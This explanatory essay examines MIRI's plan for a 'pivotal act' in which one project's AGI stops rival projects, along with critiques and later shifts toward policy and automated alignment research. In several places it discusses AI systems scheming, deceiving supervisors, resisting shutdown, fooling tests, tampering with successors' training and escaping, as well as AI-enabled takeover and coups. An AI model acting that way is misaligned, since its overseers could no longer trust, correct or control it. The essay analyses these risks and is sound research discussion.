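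The documents cited in the *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* discussion support different people's accounts, depending on the year. In a video posted in 2011, Yudkowsky explained the reasoning behind the institute: "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us." By early 2013 he and Luke Muehlhauser, then its executive director, had compromised on new bylaws that tasked the organisation with doing research, raising awareness, advising others and, "as necessary", implementing a smarter-than-human intelligence itself. The 2017 post and Bensinger's correction put MIRI firmly in the role of adviser.

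Dai therefore has the stronger case about the years up to 2013, the period he was mainly writing about, and Habryka about MIRI's public position from 2017. Taylor's uncertainty fits the years of confidential research, which left little public record. But an adviser's plan works only if another project is fit to carry it out.

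## Why the plan's own conditions were not met

In November 2017 an AI researcher asked what a good AGI project would look like. Yudkowsky's answer, *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, gave six requirements, much the same as those MIRI listed that year for an adequate project. He thought the hardest to meet was having a technical leader who expects alignment to be terribly difficult and can invent new ways of achieving it. He graded each requirement on a scale. On security, a project earned the lowest grade if strangers could not wander through the building, and was adequate if a major government could not quietly steal its code without unusual effort.

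MIRI published the text in 2022. Yudkowsky had written that no project on Earth came close to the standard, so a researcher who wanted to serve the common good had no suitable project to join. He guessed that DeepMind might have a chance if it closed off its research, tightened its security and somehow acquired the right attitude to alignment, and he placed OpenAI further behind.

### A lead of a year or more

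In his summary, Yudkowsky called for a lead of at least a year over less cautious projects, but he graded only a two-year lead as "adequate". He expected the winning project to spend at least a year with an AGI that it could not yet align well enough to carry out even a minimal pivotal act. During that year, anyone who had the code could strip out its safeguards, run it at full power and destroy the world. The project therefore needed the lead to have time for its safety work, and it needed secrecy to keep the lead. He thought stolen ideas would be nearly as bad as stolen code, because a rival who had them could build an unalignable AGI with a tenth of the labour.

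If safety work makes development 20 per cent slower, a year of development takes the careful project about ten weeks longer. A project with a two-year lead would still be well ahead after that delay, but one with a seven-week lead would fall behind.

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, while the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The top place has changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's news report *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Only GPT-4's lead came near Yudkowsky's minimum, and GPT-4 was far too weak for a pivotal act.

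These figures track models, so a company's new model can overtake its old one. In Epoch's table, OpenAI's GPT-5 scores highest among the models released by early August 2025, and GPT-5 Pro passes it in October. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro beats both on 18 November. OpenAI's lead as a company therefore lasted more than three months, still far short of a year. The margins are also small. By June 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro has 161.3 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has 161.0, and the uncertainty in each score is many times larger than the gap.

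Yudkowsky also worried about everyone behind the runner-up. He thought only a few actors would have AGI for a period of three months to two years. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, which is near the short end of that range. It also reports that Chinese models have lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

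The index has limitations, and some of them could hide the kind of lead the plan needed. It mostly scores models that companies have released, so a laboratory could be well ahead with an unreleased system. Epoch AI also warns that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, which makes some models look more capable than they are. If makers of open-weight models do this more than others, the real gap is wider than four months. The benchmarks also do not measure the skills a pivotal act would take, such as designing molecular machines, and one company might be far ahead in those without anyone noticing.

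The most important exception would be a sudden takeoff. If an AI went from human level to superintelligence in three days, a seven-week lead would be plenty for overpowering rivals. MIRI's researchers expected something like this, which is why they thought a limited AGI need not be competitive. But a fast takeoff would not give the project more time beforehand to get alignment right, and seven weeks would be too short for that. Epoch's figures are therefore stronger evidence that the lead would be too short for safety work than that it would be too short for overpowering rivals.

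People who once agreed about the danger disagree about who is to blame for losing the lead. In 2017 Yudkowsky thought that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, had been trying to build up exactly the advantage the plan needed, until Elon Musk "started an openness fad and an arms race" with OpenAI. Wei Dai puts some of the blame on MIRI, arguing in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* that its plan predictably inspired others to join the race. He cites an article reporting that Shane Legg first encountered the idea of AGI in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000, and co-founded DeepMind in 2010 after Yudkowsky introduced the founders to an investor.

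One defender of MIRI replied that these effects came from talking about AGI rather than from planning to build it. He doubted that DeepMind's founders ever saw MIRI as a competitor, and guessed that they expected it to fail to build anything powerful. He seems right about the founders' motives. But his reply is a weaker defense of the plan, because MIRI could hardly have recruited people for a careful project without telling ambitious people that AGI was possible and would decide the future.

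Careful projects also could not easily regain a lead by merging. A merger combines the partners' resources but reduces their secrecy and security to the level of the weaker partner. Yudkowsky pointed out that a project with adequate secrecy becomes part of a leaky organisation when it joins one with weaker secrecy. Staff screening has the same problem, because the merged project includes unscreened people.

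### An AI whose workings its builders understand

MIRI's eight-step chain of 2017 also required developers to be able to explain all of their system's AGI-level computation and to check the assumptions behind that explanation. They could change the system only in ways that kept such an explanation possible. MIRI took secure software as its model, which engineers write so that a security expert can explain simply why it has no unforeseen holes.

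Large neural networks, which underlie every leading AI model, do not work like this. Engineers choose the network's overall structure and a measure of success, and an automatic procedure then adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the network scores well. Nobody decides what any particular weight is for. An auditor can find the lines of code that move money in a bank's software, but no one can give him a complete list of the weights that determine whether a language model would resist being switched off.

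None of MIRI's demands is met, for this reason. The developers cannot account for all the computation, because they did not divide the problem among the parts. They can write down an assumption, such as that no part of the network is working out how to deceive its supervisors, but they have no dependable way to check it. Every round of training changes the weights without producing a new explanation. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, have traced some behaviours to particular parts of a network. This is useful evidence, but MIRI asked for an account of all the computation, because the dangerous computation might be in the part nobody had explained.

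MIRI anticipated the difficulty in its 2017 strategy update, where it put more weight on scenarios in which AGI would share features with the machine learning of the day. It also wrote that a deep understanding of how an AI's cognition achieves its objectives was probably critical for alignment. If both judgements were right, the plan's central safety condition would be hardest to meet on the most likely route to AGI.

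MIRI responded by starting new lines of research that year, which it kept private to avoid hastening AGI. It had modest hopes for its public work. Nate Soares, who set the organisation's strategy, rated expected progress from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"). He gave a 1 to both error tolerance (making AIs that stay safe when their designers make mistakes) and value specification (giving an AI the right goals).

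In December 2020 Soares announced that the research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. MIRI began searching for other plans. In 2022 a staff member explained in the discussion under *Six Dimensions* that the work had produced some results, but too slowly for the time the leadership thought was left. Some MIRI researchers continued it, while Yudkowsky and Soares had no new direction promising enough to work on themselves.

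The failure is stronger evidence that such understanding was hard for one small organisation, which had planned to spend about $2.25 million in 2017, than that it is impossible. The same staff member thought the best hope was for hundreds of people to try hundreds of approaches, after which much of the field could move to whichever worked. But he also thought that nearly everyone working full-time on alignment was assuming away the hard part, for instance by supposing that the first AI able to perform a pivotal act would be safe by default.

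Dai raises a problem that more research would not solve. He argues that a small team working fast and in secret cannot trust its own checks, however many times it repeats them. He compares this to cryptography, where experts have published security proofs that the whole field had every incentive to find mistakes in, and years later someone has discovered that a proof rested on a false assumption about what an attacker could do. Alignment is less well understood than cryptography, and a secret project would have far fewer people looking for mistakes.

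Another participant objected that this argument would also rule out secure cryptography, yet cryptographers do build systems that are probably quite secure, with guarantees that hold under stated conditions. If a design for a safe task AGI survived comprehensive scrutiny, he would be inclined to use it. But cryptographers gain confidence in their designs by publishing them for strangers to attack, and Yudkowsky's conditions forbid publication and even restrict what members of the project may tell each other. The secrecy that protects the project's lead therefore excludes most of the people who might find a fatal assumption in the design. A few carefully screened outsiders could help, but much less than an entire profession could.

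### A task whose effect lasts

Suppose a project has both the lead and the understanding, and its AI melts the world's GPUs. Dai objects that the race would restart. That objection is decisive if the AI acts only once, but weaker if it keeps watch afterward, and Yudkowsky's 2017 text shows that he had an AI that keeps watch in mind.

He expected the first task AGI to stay far below real superintelligence, with its operators working hard to supervise it and barely able to keep it safe. Such an AI could not defend anyone against an unrestricted superintelligence, so it would have to stop anyone from ever building one. It could not do this unobtrusively while leaving other AGI projects alone. Its operators would have to watch those projects so closely that running any further AGI task on the original system would be simpler and safer. One group would thus hold a veto over every use of AGI, including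 uploading people, enhancing human intelligence, or building a better AI to carry out CEV.

This answers Dai, but it weakens one argument for a task AGI, which was supposed to be easier to align than a sovereign partly because a task has an end. If the task is to keep the whole world from building a superintelligence, the end may be decades away. The AI has to stay safe and obedient until then, and the risk again grows every year. More also depends on the operators. Yudkowsky feared a future in which 99.9 per cent of thinking beings had no civil rights because somebody on Earth had once decided that simulated minds were not people, and he thought that might be much worse than extinction.

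The uploading version of the act avoids Dai's objection differently, because it does not at first try to stop anyone. New chips do not matter if the fifty uploaded researchers solve alignment before a rival builds a dangerous AI. It also needs a much smaller lead once the uploads are running, since seven weeks at 10,000 times normal speed would give them about 1,300 years to think.

The uploads could not run 1,300 years of experiments, however, because their computers would be no faster than before. A month-long training run would seem to them to last more than 800 years. Uploading would greatly improve the odds if alignment can be solved by thought alone, but if it takes repeated trials on large models, seven weeks is enough for only one such run. Even if the uploads succeeded, they would still have to find a lasting way to keep every other project from causing a disaster. Uploading also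 would not shorten the year that Yudkowsky expected the project to need before its AI could safely build the uploading device.

Thomas Cederborg, who found the flaw in one version of CEV, thinks time could run short even without rivals. His essay *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time* assumes almost everything the plan needs. In its scenario, a group has been enhancing its members' intelligence, trying each new method on only a quarter of them in case of side effects. A limited AI uploads the group, permanently removes the threat from every competing project, gives the group unlimited time, and keeps everyone calm and sane. A majority can vote to launch a sovereign AI or to take away the vote of members whose enhancement has gone wrong.

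The most recently enhanced members then realise that the latest method has changed their values. If the other members find out, they may vote to exclude them from any say over the sovereign's design, so the recently enhanced members have reason to launch quickly. A popular design already exists, and nobody has found a serious problem with it. They are also now the cleverest in the group and probably the most persuasive. They can even argue honestly that waiting is dangerous, because a later enhancement might produce someone who hides alien values.

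So the group launches a design that nobody has examined properly. Cederborg argues that its members' intelligence might not protect them, because building an AI that pursues a given goal and finding the flaws in that goal are separate skills. Being able to put a man on the moon did not make engineers good at predicting how the moon programme would affect society. The flaw he found in CEV, a well-known proposal, had gone unnoticed for years.

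Cederborg admits that each added detail makes his story less likely. He tells it to refute the claim that a successful act is certain to leave ample time, and one coherent counterexample is enough for that, though it does not show that time would probably be short. His simpler case needs no enhancement or uploads. An ordinary electorate controls the limited AI, and a two-thirds majority can launch a sovereign. The majority favours one design, but a minority with different values grows every year, so the majority may decide to launch it while it still can. Voters and politicians have behaved like this often enough to make this believable.

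Arbital's fifty researchers fall between these cases. They have no newly enhanced members to exclude, so Cederborg's exact trigger is missing. But a thousand years of argument is likely to drive people apart even without enhancement, and any faction that wanted to hurry could point to real rivals outside. If decisions had to be unanimous, a minority wouldn't have to fear losing its say, but the most stubborn of the fifty could hold out for concessions. Cederborg proposes studying possible goals for a sovereign now, so that a rushed group would at least have a list of known mistakes. Uploading therefore deals fairly well with the restarting race but less well with politics inside the winning project, which more thinking time could make worse.

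### MIRI turns to governments

In 2023 MIRI changed its strategy. Its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. The main aim was now an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems far better and could keep them out of reckless hands.

Bourgon explained that MIRI had not pursued such an agreement earlier because the difficulties of reaching and enforcing one were so obvious. Until recently, MIRI had placed much more hope in using aligned AI to stop the spread of dangerous AI, even though the technical work was going badly. It had since become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and more hopeful about persuading people.

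Progress in AI and the public's response to it had both contributed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed some of MIRI's staff more than they had expected, and made it seem more plausible that people could build a world-destroying AGI with few or no further advances in algorithms. The public and policymakers had also taken the risk of extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected. Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* calling for a worldwide moratorium on large training runs was the magazine's most-read page for a week. The heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. At a Senate forum that Bourgon attended, the majority leader opened by asking the guests how likely they thought doomsday was.

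Bourgon still wrote that such policy work seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan he and his colleagues knew of seemed even less likely to work. This comparison depends as much on MIRI's pessimism about alignment research as on its new hope that politicians will act, so someone who thought the research was going well could accept all of Bourgon's evidence about public opinion and yet disagree with him.

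One colleague disagreed for a different reason, arguing in a note to the announcement that research was still MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term. She thought the debate needed technical arguments for government scientists, regulators and laboratory decision-makers more than philosophical arguments for the public. Over the next one to three years, she expected more from influencing the laboratories and building a scientific consensus on the risks than from hoping for substantial regulation.

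Yudkowsky and Soares had meanwhile moved further from the 2017 plan than the change in priorities required. They now believed that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its present level of intelligence, but should first enhance human minds, for instance by uploading them, and leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted. Soares thought regulators would also find this easier to judge, since it is much clearer whether an upload has worked than whether an AGI is safe.

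Uploading had been one possible use of a task AGI. In the new plan, people would have to develop it without an AGI, while governments held back everyone trying to build one. A reader of the announcement objected that uploading, or any serious enhancement, was probably many decades away, while extremely dangerous AI was probably only a few years away. If he is right about both, the halt would have to last most of a lifetime.

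## Objections to one project acting alone, and the replies

MIRI turned to governments mainly because it had lost hope of aligning an AGI in time. A year earlier, other researchers had rejected the pivotal act for reasons that would hold even if the engineering worked. They objected to how the plan would affect the people who adopted it and to imposing it on everyone else.

### What the plan does to the project that adopts it

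In 2022, before he wrote *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Andrew Critch argued that an institution planning to use AGI to shut down every other AGI project by force would suffer for that plan long before it had an AGI to carry it out. He used "force" to include acts that need not injure anyone, such as wiping a competitor's data, sending tiny robots to destroy its chips, and generating media campaigns to get it closed by legal means. He also included demonstrating such powers and then making threats.

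A project with this aim must hire people who will accept a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. Critch expected outside institutions to notice and stop cooperating. He also expected the staff's sense of "us against the world" to fade as the project grew and people moved between companies. A recruit who voiced an ordinary outsider's opinion would then start to look like a possible defector. In the later post he adds that a chief executive who employs people willing to break into other companies for the greater good has to wonder whether one of them will leave with the AGI on a thumb drive and use it against him.

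Planning for one project to act alone would also make developers less careful. A team that had waited years to make a difference and finally held a powerful technology would feel pressure to use it before competitors could stop the team or defend themselves. Those competitors would probably know about the plan, since staff change jobs and talk. A laboratory that expects to be attacked if it comes second has a strong reason to hurry, and its employees have reason to fear being hurt if a raid on the hardware goes wrong. If Critch is right, the intention alone makes everyone take more risks, which increases the chance of the disaster that the act is supposed to prevent.

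Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that "safer" can mean two things. A policy can be less likely to cause a bad outcome, or less likely to be followed by one. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the American drug regulator stopped laboratories from using their own tests. This reduced the harm that bad tests could do, but in his view the lack of testing did far more harm. Similarly, a project that gives up pivotal acts may be less likely to destroy the world itself but make it more likely that someone else will. Bensinger expected careful projects to already be slower than careless ones. He did not want them to rush into a half-baked plan, but he thought any unnecessary delay while they built and aligned an AGI would leave them less time for safety.

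This reply answers Critch's points about hiring and morale, since a project might reasonably accept those drawbacks to save the world. It is weaker against his points about racing and fear, because those would make the whole world less safe, and Bensinger says that is the kind of safety that matters. A defender of the plan could answer that rivals are racing anyway, so the intention adds little. Nobody can check this, because Critch knew of no successful laboratory that had accepted the plan, and his account is a prediction about how such a project would go.

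### From "someone must stop them" to "we must stop them"

Critch had heard the same argument for a pivotal act from dozens of people. Some were joking, but at least a dozen held to it when he pressed them. It runs as follows:

1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it with great care.
2. If the first group to build a safe AGI allows other projects to carry on, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI that kills everyone.
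3. The first group should therefore use its AGI to destroy the other projects' hardware.

Critch accepted the two premises but changed "if the group allows" to "if the world allows". The conclusion then follows only with a further premise, that nobody except the first group could stop the others. Critch thought this premise false, because a company on its way to AGI will probably develop other surprising capabilities first. It can demonstrate these to influential, neutral people who had not believed them possible, and those people can help to bring in regulation. The company then doesn't have to do everything itself, by force, at the last minute.

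Critch agrees that humanity should have a way to destroy dangerous hardware quickly, for example with non-nuclear devices that disable electronics through an electromagnetic pulse, but he does not think AGI developers should be the ones planning to build it. Humanity might need this capability if an AGI leaked onto the internet or a reckless state was building an AGI, and such devices would do less damage than bombs. A city may want police who can break down doors without wanting one of its building firms to have that power over the others. Critch adds that such an operation is dangerous enough when people run it, and that an AGI in charge might be deceiving them.

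One reader replied to Critch that people who talk about pivotal acts have in mind a world much like the present one, where they worry about extinction and most organisations do not. He argued that telling them the job belongs to the United Nations is useless if they can't get the United Nations to care, and that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. He agreed with Critch that advocating aggressive action by one group is harmful, but thought the people Critch criticised were pessimistic about institutions and had not made a logical mistake.

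The usual argument for one project acting alone is invalid as stated, but adding a premise about the failure of institutions repairs it. How much help outsiders will give is then a factual question. Another reader described a trade-off between the political ability to get such help and technical ability. Someone who could build an aligned superintelligence in a basement would need no political ability, while someone who already ruled the world would need no technical ability. Any realistic plan falls in between, and the less it has of one, the more it needs of the other. Critch welcomed this suggestion. The trade-off also explains how giving up the single act could lower the standard for the AI, since the AI need not be powerful enough to do what governments or other companies can do instead.

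### Are the alternatives gentler, or only vaguer?

As an example of what he wanted instead, Critch imagined an "immune system" for the internet that many states and companies would build together. It would have much better security and a network of pulse devices to disable hardware running rogue AI.

Yudkowsky asked who would monitor every computer in the world under Critch's plan, and what would happen to a country that refused. He also asked whether the plan would involve killing political leaders who opposed it, and whether anyone could be sure that the authority in charge would stay friendly to its citizens. He said he had used the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be frank that such things are scary. He argued that other proposals sound milder because they leave out the steps, and that nobody can tell whether Critch has a less frightening plan until Critch makes it less vague.

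A commenter who knew a good deal about hardware security reached a similar view of the pulse devices. He believed that non-nuclear ones still depend on an explosive charge, which would make the network something like a set of missiles that fire when software flags a computer as running a rogue AI. He wondered how often it would fire by mistake, and what would happen if the suspect computer were in Russia or China.

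Critch asked his readers to set aside whether the immune system would be enough, because his subject was who should act. Yudkowsky's questions are about how much force is needed. If they have no good answers, sharing the work among twenty governments will not make it any gentler for a government outside the group. Sharing it would still give more people the chance to stop a mistake, and it would remove the fear that one company is about to attack the rest.

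### Must any one act be decisive?

Paul Christiano raised a different doubt in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), published two weeks after *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect disaster. Christiano called the notion of a pivotal act misguided. He argued that aligned AIs could speed up alignment research, demonstrate convincingly how dangerous unaligned AI is, and use up the "free energy" that a rogue AI would otherwise exploit, meaning easy gains that nobody has yet taken, such as unpatched software or obvious ways to make money. Each of these would reduce the risk somewhat without having to end it. Christiano thought that the search for one decisive act led people to unrealistic pictures of what AI laboratories should do.

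Christiano also thought the plan's means were out of proportion to its ends. In many of Yudkowsky's examples, a laboratory gains overwhelming power and then uses it for something fairly modest, such as restricting powerful computers. But the same power would let the laboratory dictate anything else it liked, and existing states would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. Christiano expected them to respond strongly, and he expected a secret takeover to be much harder than Yudkowsky supposed.

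Christiano granted that people may not agree about the danger until it has arrived, that the world could well respond in a totally unproductive way even if they did agree, and that a ban on powerful AI would need a kind of cooperation between states that has often failed when the stakes were clearer. In 2019 he had given humanity even odds of rising to such a challenge, and COVID had lowered his estimate. He still thought a policy success of this kind, though historically unusual, was much more likely than Yudkowsky thought survival was by any route. Anyone who gives humanity, say, a 1 per cent chance of survival cannot dismiss a policy as hopeless because it has a 5 per cent chance of success. MIRI made much the same comparison when it changed its strategy the following year.

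Bensinger's best reply is that attackers have the advantage over defenders. He thought that even if, five years after the invention of AGI, people had aligned AIs exactly as powerful as the strongest unaligned ones, they would still have to carry out a pivotal act at once or die. Without one, they would survive only if every misaligned system happened not to find a way of killing everyone.

Christiano replied that the same words could describe terrorists, who also "just happen" not to have found a way. He expected the danger to grow gradually, and states to respond with better defences, laws and treaties. He thought they might eventually need something like a strong world government, but that ordinary political change or conflict between states was more likely than a laboratory to produce one. He also argued that if AIs do most of the world's science, many times faster than people do, five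 calendar years may contain thousands of years' worth of thinking, so people today do not need to solve the problems that arise then.

These answers assume that many aligned AIs of intermediate strength will exist and have time to work. If one system goes from harmless to overwhelming in a week, no slightly weaker systems will have patched the software, taken the easy gains, or done thousands of years of thinking before it strikes.

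The alignment researcher Jan Kulveit thought the concept of a pivotal act obscured gradual alternatives. On his reading, the definition excludes a measure with a good chance of persuading a fifth of AI developers each year to take safety seriously. Yet if that measure worked, and persuaded a fifth of the remaining developers each year, about two-thirds would be persuaded within five years, though no single year would have looked decisive.

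Kulveit also described how one sharp distinction leads to others. People divide acts into pivotal and ordinary, and then AIs into those strong enough for a pivotal act and those that are not. Next they divide safety tools into those that work on strong systems and those that work only on weak ones. Partial progress then looks worthless, but only because people have divided everything into two categories. He challenged readers to name any pivotal acts from the past three billion years.

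Bensinger thought the challenge proved little, because AGI would be unprecedented and need not follow the pattern of earlier events. He also denied that he generally expected change to be sudden, saying that whether it is continuous depends on the case.

Bensinger said he was glad that people were considering pivotal processes, but he thought that long plans with many steps had more places to fail. Yudkowsky's deck-of-cards picture also leaves room for many small improvements, so the definition matters less than Kulveit suggests. The two men mostly disagree about the odds. Bensinger thought that a large majority of humanity's hope lay in someone carrying out a pivotal act, while Kulveit guessed that acts planned as pivotal had perhaps a 2 to 5 per cent chance of being the solution.

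### Could a small team ever be sure enough to launch?

Wei Dai's objection in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* would apply even if alignment were easy. An AI design may have what he calls illegible safety problems, flaws that are hard to notice or to explain to the people in charge. Dai uses a comparison with cryptography to argue that a small team cannot trust its own checks to find them all, so it cannot have good grounds for confidence even in a sound design. The project is therefore pointless if the team is careful enough to see this and never launches, and reckless if it launches anyway.

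Dai aimed this objection at MIRI's old plan to build a sovereign AI. He also objected that MIRI would have been relying on its own controversial theory of what makes things right or wrong. He says he would press that point less against a task AGI, though such an AI would still depend on unsettled philosophy, for example about how to make decisions. He applies the rest of his objections to both kinds of AI.

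Steven Byrnes took MIRI's side in the discussion, though he estimated that his comment was three-quarters honest opinion and one-quarter devil's advocacy. As he understood it, the case for the plan was that it was very bad but every other plan was worse, and listing the plan's faults does not answer that case. He expected that if governments jointly built AGI in an institution like CERN, the European physics laboratory, the project would also rely on disputed philosophy, overlook hidden flaws and leave a few key people in a position to seize enormous power. It would probably also endanger a public that had not agreed to it, and if it waited for the whole world to agree, somebody else would build AGI in the meantime.

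Dai would rather pause or slow AI development, and since about 2011 he has suggested using the time to raise human intelligence. Byrnes doubted that more geniuses would help, because he thought the existing ones had done more to advance unsafe AI than safe AI.

Byrnes is right that the team has to compare launching with holding back. Launching improves the odds of survival whenever the chance that the AI works as intended is greater than the chance that humanity survives if the team holds back. If the AI has a 50 per cent chance of working as intended, launching is sensible when humanity's chance without it is 5 per cent, but monstrous when that chance is 80 per cent. The team doesn't need certainty, so Dai's choice between pointless and reckless is too strict.

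His worry about hidden flaws still applies to the estimate of *a*. A team that has missed a fatal problem will set *a* too high, and its members may also be biased by the years they have spent on the design. If several teams make the calculation, the one that overestimates *a* the most will tend to launch first. Dai thinks it was lucky that MIRI's ideas fell well short of working, because MIRI might otherwise have had a high chance of destroying the world itself.

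### Who agreed to this?

A pivotal act changes everyone's future. Dai argues that most people, if told about it, would not trust MIRI or any similar group to carry it out, and that the group would therefore have to break ethical rules that most people hold. He compares this with the recent *Statement on Superintelligence*, whose signatories oppose building superintelligence without strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it is safe.

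One participant in the discussion who had signed that statement still said he might tell a team with a real solution to go ahead. When Dai pointed out the apparent contradiction, he replied that nobody should build AGI, but that if someone was going to anyway, it might be right to build an aligned one first. His conditions included a "sane and moral" way of settling who would govern the result. Dai asked whether anyone had ever written down such a method, and doubted that speed and secrecy would allow it. The exception is also hard to limit, because every project in a race can say that someone else is going to build AGI anyway.

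Later writers have worried about a small group controlling an AI, even one that does exactly as it is told. According to *How to Make the Future Better*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar identify several ways advanced AI could help people overthrow a government. AIs could be loyal to one leader instead of an institution, or have secret loyalties that nobody can detect. A small group could also have sole access to powerful skills in strategy and cyberwarfare. The plan for a pivotal act requires the project to have this sole access.

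The fullest reply to the legitimacy objection is *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (So8res, 2022), by Nate Soares of MIRI. Soares agrees that a few people must not decide how the future goes, and he would prefer a healthy worldwide collaboration to manage the arrival of AGI. He argues that since none exists, the job falls to whoever is there at the time, and that doing nothing means letting the world end.

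Soares therefore argues that the group should first remove the immediate danger, and then hand the larger question to a process that leaves room for people's morals to improve. He asks readers to imagine that the Romans had fixed their values in place forever. Fixing the values of a modern company or country, or those chosen by a vote of everyone now alive, would be a similar mistake.

He thought the second part would go well. With no one about to destroy the world, people could take as long as they liked, and he knew of no serious alignment researcher who wanted to impose their own values. Any group that solved alignment would also have shown unusual competence and sanity, and he expected those traits to go together with a willingness to give up control.

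Soares wanted a future that was "great on its own terms". One reader objected to the phrase and asked whose terms those could be if not some human's. Another supported him but saw a painful drawback, because a future that people leave free could contain torture.

Soares answers the charge that the group would lock in its own opinions, provided its members are as he describes them, but that is a lot to assume. The researchers he knew might not be the people giving the orders, and a brilliant engineer can still enjoy power. Thomas Cederborg's story of a group that rushes to launch a sovereign AI shows how even well-meaning members might fail to wait.

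Soares says much less about consent. He argues that other people should not mind because the group has good intentions, but nobody asks them beforehand. His defence is necessity, as it would be for someone who breaks into a burning house. We accept that defence when the fire is obvious, but most of the people affected here do not yet think there is an emergency.

### The cost of making the subject taboo

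Critch wrote partly to discourage jokes about melting chip factories, because a listener who can't tell whether the speaker is serious may be badly frightened. Bensinger thought Critch was in effect inviting people to shun the idea of a pivotal act and anyone who defended it. He argued that even someone who thinks a pivotal act will probably be unnecessary should allow some chance that it will be needed. If it is needed and respectable people have refused to discuss it, humanity will either have no plan or rush into one at the last minute, without the years of scrutiny that might have exposed its flaws. Bensinger wanted experts to debate such plans openly and put probabilities on them. He blamed much of the present danger on people saying what sounds normal instead of what they believe.

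Kulveit saw the opposite pressure on LessWrong, where much of this argument took place. He said many people there treated sudden change and pivotal acts as orthodoxy and dismissed gentler proposals as wishful thinking. He wanted more talk there of "boring" solutions that most of the world could agree on.

Critch objects to companies that intend to carry out a pivotal act, not to other people discussing one. Military analysts, for example, study surprise attacks without working for an army that plans one. But studying an act is not fully separate from intending it, because a detailed public plan for destroying a rival's chips would alarm that rival no matter who wrote it, and more so if the writers had close ties to an AI laboratory.

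### Sudden progress, default doom and persuadable governments

Much of this depends on how suddenly AIs will become dangerous. Bensinger expects a jump because he thinks physics, biology and chemistry require largely the same skills: forming hypotheses, noticing anomalies and deciding which experiments are worth doing. Humans evolved no special equipment for any science, yet once they could do one they could do them all. Christiano expects gradual gains, with AIs improving AI as human researchers do, a little better each year. He also doubts that an AI could hide great abilities until it was ready to attack, because training constantly rewards impressive performance and selects against systems that hold back.

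*Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, whose writer is not an alignment researcher, concluded that the evidence so far favored Christiano's view. No sharp jump had occurred, although companies were already using AI heavily in AI research. Developers were training models on large numbers of short tasks and then using them in larger projects alongside people, much as Christiano had predicted.

Others in the discussion thought the gap was smaller. One recalled that Christiano had lost a bet about the International Mathematical Olympiad. This person had spoken to him a few days earlier and reported that he now gave only a 40 per cent chance to a slow takeoff. Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which the economy doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

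Another commenter argued that danger could arrive suddenly even if progress is steady. Abilities could rise by the same amount with each new model while the danger stayed near zero, until one model could fool its tests, tamper with the training of its successors and escape. The record up to 2026 is therefore stronger evidence against a sudden leap in ability than against a sudden onset of danger.

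People also disagree about what happens if nobody acts. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky wrote that existing methods were not on course to produce a powerful AI that would refrain from killing everyone. If that is the default, *b* in the rule above is close to zero and a desperate act is easy to justify. Kulveit thought that people who were even slightly more hopeful should be much less keen on plans that might make things far better or far worse. Bensinger rejected the comparison to a gamble and likened a pivotal act to a particular key for a particular lock, but people disagree about whether such an act is the only way to avoid disaster.

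Another question is whether governments will listen. One of Critch's readers suspected that the libertarian background of some founders of AI safety had made them underrate the state. Another observed that a shock such as COVID does not make officials wiser but can change their priorities, so it helps to have met them and prepared a proposal beforehand. The public reaction to GPT-4 persuaded MIRI itself that it had been too pessimistic on this point. Planning to act alone also makes persuasion harder, because a laboratory will struggle to convince governments of its warnings about AGI if they suspect it of preparing to use one against their companies.

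## Using AI to do the alignment research

If AIs improve gradually, as Christiano expects, there should be a period when they are good enough to help with alignment research but still too weak to overpower anyone. Many researchers hope to have AIs do most of the work of aligning their successors during that period. People call this plan bootstrapping, or automated alignment. It includes no decisive act. The AIs produce experiments, code and papers, and people decide what to do with them.

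### From one agent to the next

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, lay out the plan clearly, although they do so to criticise it. They work at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. They number successive AI systems from Agent 0 upwards, each more capable than the last. Slightly simplified, the plan runs as follows:

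1. *Build a trustworthy first researcher.* Agent 0 can write code, run experiments and design tests about as well as a human researcher. Its developers confirm that it is not scheming, meaning that it is not covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective.
2. *Put many copies to work.* Copies of Agent 0 and human researchers look for ways to align Agent 1. People still set the research directions.
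3. *Check the results.* The team combines all the evidence into an estimate of the probability that Agent 1 is not scheming. This estimate must be accurate as well as reassuring.
4. *Repeat.* If the estimate is good enough, Agent 1 joins the workforce that studies Agent 2. The step up in ability must be small enough for each agent to manage the research on the next.
5. *Hand over.* Once the agents outperform people at every relevant alignment task, they take primary responsibility for the research.

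Agent 0 faces a far lower standard than an AI that performs a pivotal act. It does not have to defeat anyone who resists, so it needs no more ability than a good scientist. It can also be wrong quite often, as long as its colleagues can tell which papers are bad and throw them away. The operators of an AI that melts GPUs could at least see whether the GPUs had melted, but nobody can tell by looking at Agent 1 whether it would betray its makers given the chance.

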